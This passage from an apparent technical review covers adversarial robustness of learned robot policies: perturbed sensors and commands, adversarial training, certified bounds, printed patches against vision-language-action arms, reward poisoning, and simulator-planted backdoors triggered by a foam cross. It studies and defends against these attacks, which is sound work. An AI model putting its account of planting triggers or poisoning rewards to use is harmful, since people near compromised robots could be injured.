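| Sensor data | A false orientation reading | Sensor error | The robot's computer or network |
| Commands | A false speed command or motor target | Unwanted movement | The robot's computer or network |
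| Reward data | False scores during training | Reward error | The training data |
| The training simulator | A hidden rule that links a signal to a harmful movement | A habit that appears only with the signal | Software that the designers install |

Attacks on the first three targets in the table can begin at any time, while attacks on the last two do their damage before the robot starts work. The table has no row for look-ahead errors. To cause one, an attacker would probably have to corrupt the data a planner uses to learn its model of the world.

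### The worst case within set limits

In the worst-case version of the control problem, an opponent alters the observations, the executed commands or both. The designers look for the policy π that does best against the most harmful alterations:

max over π, min over δ and η of E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + … ]

where aₜ = π(zₜ + δₜ) + ηₜ, with ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε_z and ‖ηₜ‖ ≤ ε_a

At each step t, the opponent adds δₜ to the observation zₜ and ηₜ to the policy's command. The limits ε_z and ε_a cap the sizes of δₜ and ηₜ, respectively. If both limits are zero, this is the ordinary problem with no opponent. The opponent cannot change the true state directly, but it can make the robot move wrongly, which soon changes the state.

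The limits on the opponent should reflect what could really happen. Shi and colleagues applied this idea to a much stronger ANYmal policy, which Miki and colleagues had taken on a mountain hike. The opponent could shift the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3° and choose speed commands of up to 0.5 m/s. The orientation errors were no larger than natural ones, since the estimate was already off by almost 3° at its worst on a flat indoor floor.

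The attack made the physical robot lose its balance on flat ground, and the team stopped the test before it fell. When they scaled the orientation errors down to 2°, the same opponent failed.

In simulation, the team also let the opponent push the robot's feet with a force of up to 15 N. False orientations, false speed commands and pushes each failed to make the robot fall when used alone, but any two of them together caused a fall.

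### Training against an opponent

Adversarial training uses an opponent to find a policy's weaknesses and fix them. The designers freeze the policy and train the opponent to topple the robot. They then freeze the opponent, train the policy to withstand it, and repeat both steps.

The opponent needs a suitable reward of its own. When Shi and colleagues gave it the robot's reward with the sign reversed, the opponent made the robot walk badly but never made it fall. The opponent gained reward whenever the robot incurred a penalty, and a fall would have ended the penalties. Rewarding the opponent for falls solved this.

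Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid against an opponent that altered both observations and commands. In simulation, they compared this with training on random faults of the same kinds and maximum sizes:

| Faults during training | Success with random faults | Success against the opponent |
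| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random | 94.4% | 0% |
| Chosen by an opponent | 97.4% | 95.7% |

A policy trained to withstand one opponent may remain vulnerable to another. After Shi and colleagues trained their simple walking policy against pushes from one side, a new opponent toppled the robot with pushes from the other. A repaired policy therefore needs testing against a new opponent. Their retrained version of the stronger policy passed such a test, with orientation errors of up to 5°, in simulation and on the physical robot.

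### Does it help against ordinary faults?

Zhang and colleagues also tested the physical G1 walking on five kinds of terrain, 20 times each, with no opponent. Success rates were higher with adversarial training than with training on random faults: 90% versus 55% on slopes, 85% versus 45% on stairs, 90% versus 70% on gravel and sand, and 95% versus 80% on grass. The adversarially trained policy started from one that was already trained, so some of the improvement could come from extra training.

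In an older paper, *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to turn a valve with a three-fingered robot hand. They repeatedly searched for the broken joints that hurt the policy most and trained it on those cases. When they then added random noise to the physical hand's commands, a fault the training had not targeted, the policy succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts, compared with 3 of 30 for an ordinary policy. But the ordinary policy had failed an earlier hardware test even with every joint working, so much of the difference may come from its poor transfer from simulation. The policy also needs a separate system to identify which joints are broken.

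How much training against an opponent worsens normal performance depends on how often the opponent attacks. Shi and colleagues exposed the robot to the opponent with a probability of 5% during retraining, and its average speed error rose by at most 0.008 m/s on any of four terrains. Zhang and colleagues found that an opponent that attacked at every step made the policy too cautious, and without disturbances it performed worse than a policy trained on random faults. They avoided this by penalizing the opponent for each attack, so it learned to attack mainly when the robot was vulnerable, such as when stepping from flat ground onto stairs. When the penalty was too high, the opponent attacked too rarely for the policy to learn much.

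Training for the worst case can therefore help against ordinary faults, at least when they resemble the ones the opponent can cause. A policy trained against small orientation errors, for example, has not been trained to handle a camera that goes black.

### What a certified bound covers

A policy that withstands every opponent its designers have trained may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate is a proven lower bound on performance that holds for every attack within a stated limit.

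One way to obtain a certificate is policy smoothing, which adds random noise to every observation. The noise partly drowns out a small attack, so the attack can change the results only a little. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, give the bound. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of unattacked runs that reach some target return. The attacker has a budget τ for the whole run:

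√(‖δ₀‖² + ‖δ₁‖² + …) ≤ τ

The share of attacked runs that reach the target is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − τ/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In practice, p has to be estimated cautiously from a limited number of runs. If p is 95%, the bound is 74% for a budget of σ, 36% for 2σ and 9% for 3σ.

A budget for the whole run allows only small errors if the attacker spreads them over many readings. If a robot walks for 20 s with 50 orientation readings a second, and both σ and τ are 3°, the attacker could make a single reading wrong by 3°, or all 1,000 readings wrong by about 0.1° each. An attack like the one on ANYmal, with errors of up to 3° in reading after reading, could far exceed this budget. More noise would allow a larger budget, but the robot would have to walk with that noise in its readings.

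Wang and colleagues confirm that certified returns are far below a policy's normal return and fall quickly towards zero as the budget grows. Their training method, which is for tasks with a limited set of possible commands, achieved certified returns up to twice those of earlier methods.

Caution during training can also improve the certified bound. In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) trained policies that accept a lower average return in exchange for less variation. This generally raised the bound, especially for large attack budgets, but too much caution lowered it again.

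### Printed patterns and the limits of pixel bounds

For camera images, a common limit is a small maximum change to each pixel. This describes faint noise well, but a printed pattern changes a few pixels by a large amount. A pattern 38 pixels wide covers less than 3% of a 224 × 224 pixel image, yet it can turn white pixels black. If the designers raised the limit for every pixel enough to allow the pattern, the attacker could replace the entire image, and no policy could rely on the camera.

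Most recent experiments with printed patterns target vision-language-action models, so the results may not carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Several of the results do come from physical robots. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed pattern cut a physical arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a pattern made a physical Franka arm stop, and the arm resumed its task when the pattern left the camera's view.

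Any unfamiliar object in view can cause part of the effect. In that paper's simulated tests, the robot failed in 23.5% of runs with nothing added and in 39.5% with an ordinary patch. With a specially designed pattern, it failed in every run when the attacker had full access to the model and in about 80% of runs without that access.

Extra training helps robots withstand attacks. In *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Yu (2026) retrained only the part of the model that processes images, and a physical arm's success rate under attack rose from 23% to 65%. In simulation, the retraining did not reduce performance when there was no attack.

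A certificate for printed patterns needs a different limit. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) allows any change inside one region of the image that fits in a square of known size. Its program covers different parts of the image in turn, so at least one cover hides the whole pattern. It certifies a command only if covering any second part of the image hardly changes that command. A certified command is therefore close to one the model would have given with the pattern hidden.

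The certificate does not guarantee that the robot will succeed, because the model may choose badly when part of the image is covered. On a physical arm, the robot succeeded in nine of ten trials without an attack, four with a printed pattern, and six with both the pattern and the defence. Only three of those six had a certificate for every command. The team had set the threshold so that up to half of unattacked runs could not receive a certificate.

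### Poisoned rewards

In reward poisoning, an attacker changes the observed rewards during training so that the robot learns a behaviour the attacker chose. The learning guarantees for corrupted rewards bound the damage that a given corruption can do. An attacker also has to consider how many changes to make, because more changes take more effort and are easier to notice.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when such an attack can succeed with little tampering relative to the length of training. The result applies to linear decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The attacker must be able to make every alternative look worse without changing the rewards for the behaviour the attacker wants. If this is possible, the robot tries the alternatives less and less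 often, so the attacker has to intervene less and less. If not, the total tampering needed keeps growing in proportion to the length of training, even against a learning algorithm with no special protection.

Suppose a robot can stand still, drive at half speed or drive at full speed, and the rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The learning algorithm assumes that a graph of reward against speed is a straight line. An attacker who wants the robot to stand still can leave the 0.2 unchanged and replace the other two rewards with 0.1 and 0. But changing the rewards cannot make the robot prefer half speed, because a straight line is never highest in the middle. An algorithm that can learn curves would not have this protection.

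The team tested the condition on three simulated tasks, including one where the attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards. They first learned linear descriptions of each task, which differed from one training run to the next. Attacks succeeded in at least 97% of the cases classed as vulnerable under the condition and failed in at least 88% of those classed as resistant. But the same task could be classed either way depending on its learned description, so the test does not prove that a real robot is safe.

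Certificates also exist for poisoned training data. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives bounds on a policy's expected return when an attacker has altered a limited amount of the recorded data used to train it.

### A simulator with a hidden rule

An attacker may not need access to the reward data. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues showed in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (February 2026) that a manipulated simulator can plant a backdoor, a harmful response that appears only when the robot observes a certain trigger. The simulator made the policy do worse when it ignored the trigger, without reading or changing any rewards.

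In simulation, policies trained this way made the attacker's chosen movement in 92.3% to 98.5% of situations with the trigger, across five continuous-control tasks. The trigger had appeared in about 1% of training steps. When the trigger was absent, the policies performed about as well as ones trained in a simulator that nobody had tampered with.

The team then moved two of the policies to physical robots with depth cameras. A Turtlebot2, a small wheeled robot, had to let another robot pass before crossing an intersection. When a foam cross hung in its view, it drove on and hit the other robot. A Fetch robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table 3 m away. With the trigger in view, it turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball.

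These demonstrations show that a backdoor can survive the move from simulation to hardware, but not how reliably. The evidence is videos and speed records from two runs per task, with no success rate. Both tasks were narrow, and the team surrounded the robots with flat walls to match the simulator and keep background objects out of view.

A finished policy can perform well even if someone tampered with the simulator that trained it, and a tester would find the trigger only by chance. Existing defences need clean training data for comparison, which a manipulated simulator cannot provide. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code engineers can inspect, although the engineers can still miss the hidden rule. Ordinary simulators also disturb observations and commands at random, so the manipulation can look like a normal feature.

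Engineers could also recompute a sample of the recorded training steps in an independent simulator. If a movement did not follow from the recorded command and the logged random disturbances, they would have reason to investigate. This check would work only if nobody had falsified the original simulator's logs.

### Matching the defence to the attack

Authenticated data carry a cryptographic signature, which shows that a reading or command came from the right device and that nobody changed it on the way. Signed speed commands would have blocked the attack on the physical ANYmal, since false orientations alone did not topple the robot in simulation. But an attack that combined false orientations with pushes would still have worked. Signatures also can't stop an attack that uses a printed pattern, because the camera correctly records what is in front of it.

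Adding sensors helps only if the same trick does not fool them all. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object lowered a robot's success rate by 14–19% when one camera could see it, and by 31–40% when three could. A sensor that works on a different principle gives better protection. Joint sensors can detect contact with a table that the camera has located wrongly, and a depth camera does not record printed colours. The foam cross did appear in a policy's depth-camera input, however, because it had a shape as well as a colour.

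Physical consistency checks, such as a monitor that tracks residuals, make large, sudden falsifications easy to spot, but they must tolerate ordinary errors. A check that accepts ANYmal's natural orientation errors of almost 3° would probably also accept most of the false readings that made the robot lose its balance.

Consistency checks and adversarial training therefore work best together, because the check limits how large an attack can be and the training prepares the policy for attacks within that limit. The retrained ANYmal policy withstood orientation errors of up to 5°, so its check could ignore natural errors and still reject any error larger than those the policy was tested against. Neither defence would remove a backdoor planted through a manipulated simulator, because the trigger is a real object and the robot moves exactly as its policy commands.
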